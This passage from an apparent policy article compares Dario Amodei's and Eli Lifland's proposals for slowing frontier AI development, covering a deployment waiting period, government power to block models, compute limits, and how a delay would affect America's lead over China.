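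Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Unless Chinese developers slowed down too, the modelled delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of an American lead of six to twelve months. That is a reason to seek an agreement first if Lifland is right about the time needed, and to prefer Amodei's modest wait if he is wrong.

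Amodei would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Johnson, he prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, because it rewards them for developing better safeguards. Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. His group supports letting the government block models but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is still too immature to settle them.

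Applying the waiting period also requires judgement, because it covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule would cover every incremental improvement. In practice, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small updates and using each one immediately to help build the next, unless legislators required it to compare every new model with the most capable one that had completed its wait.
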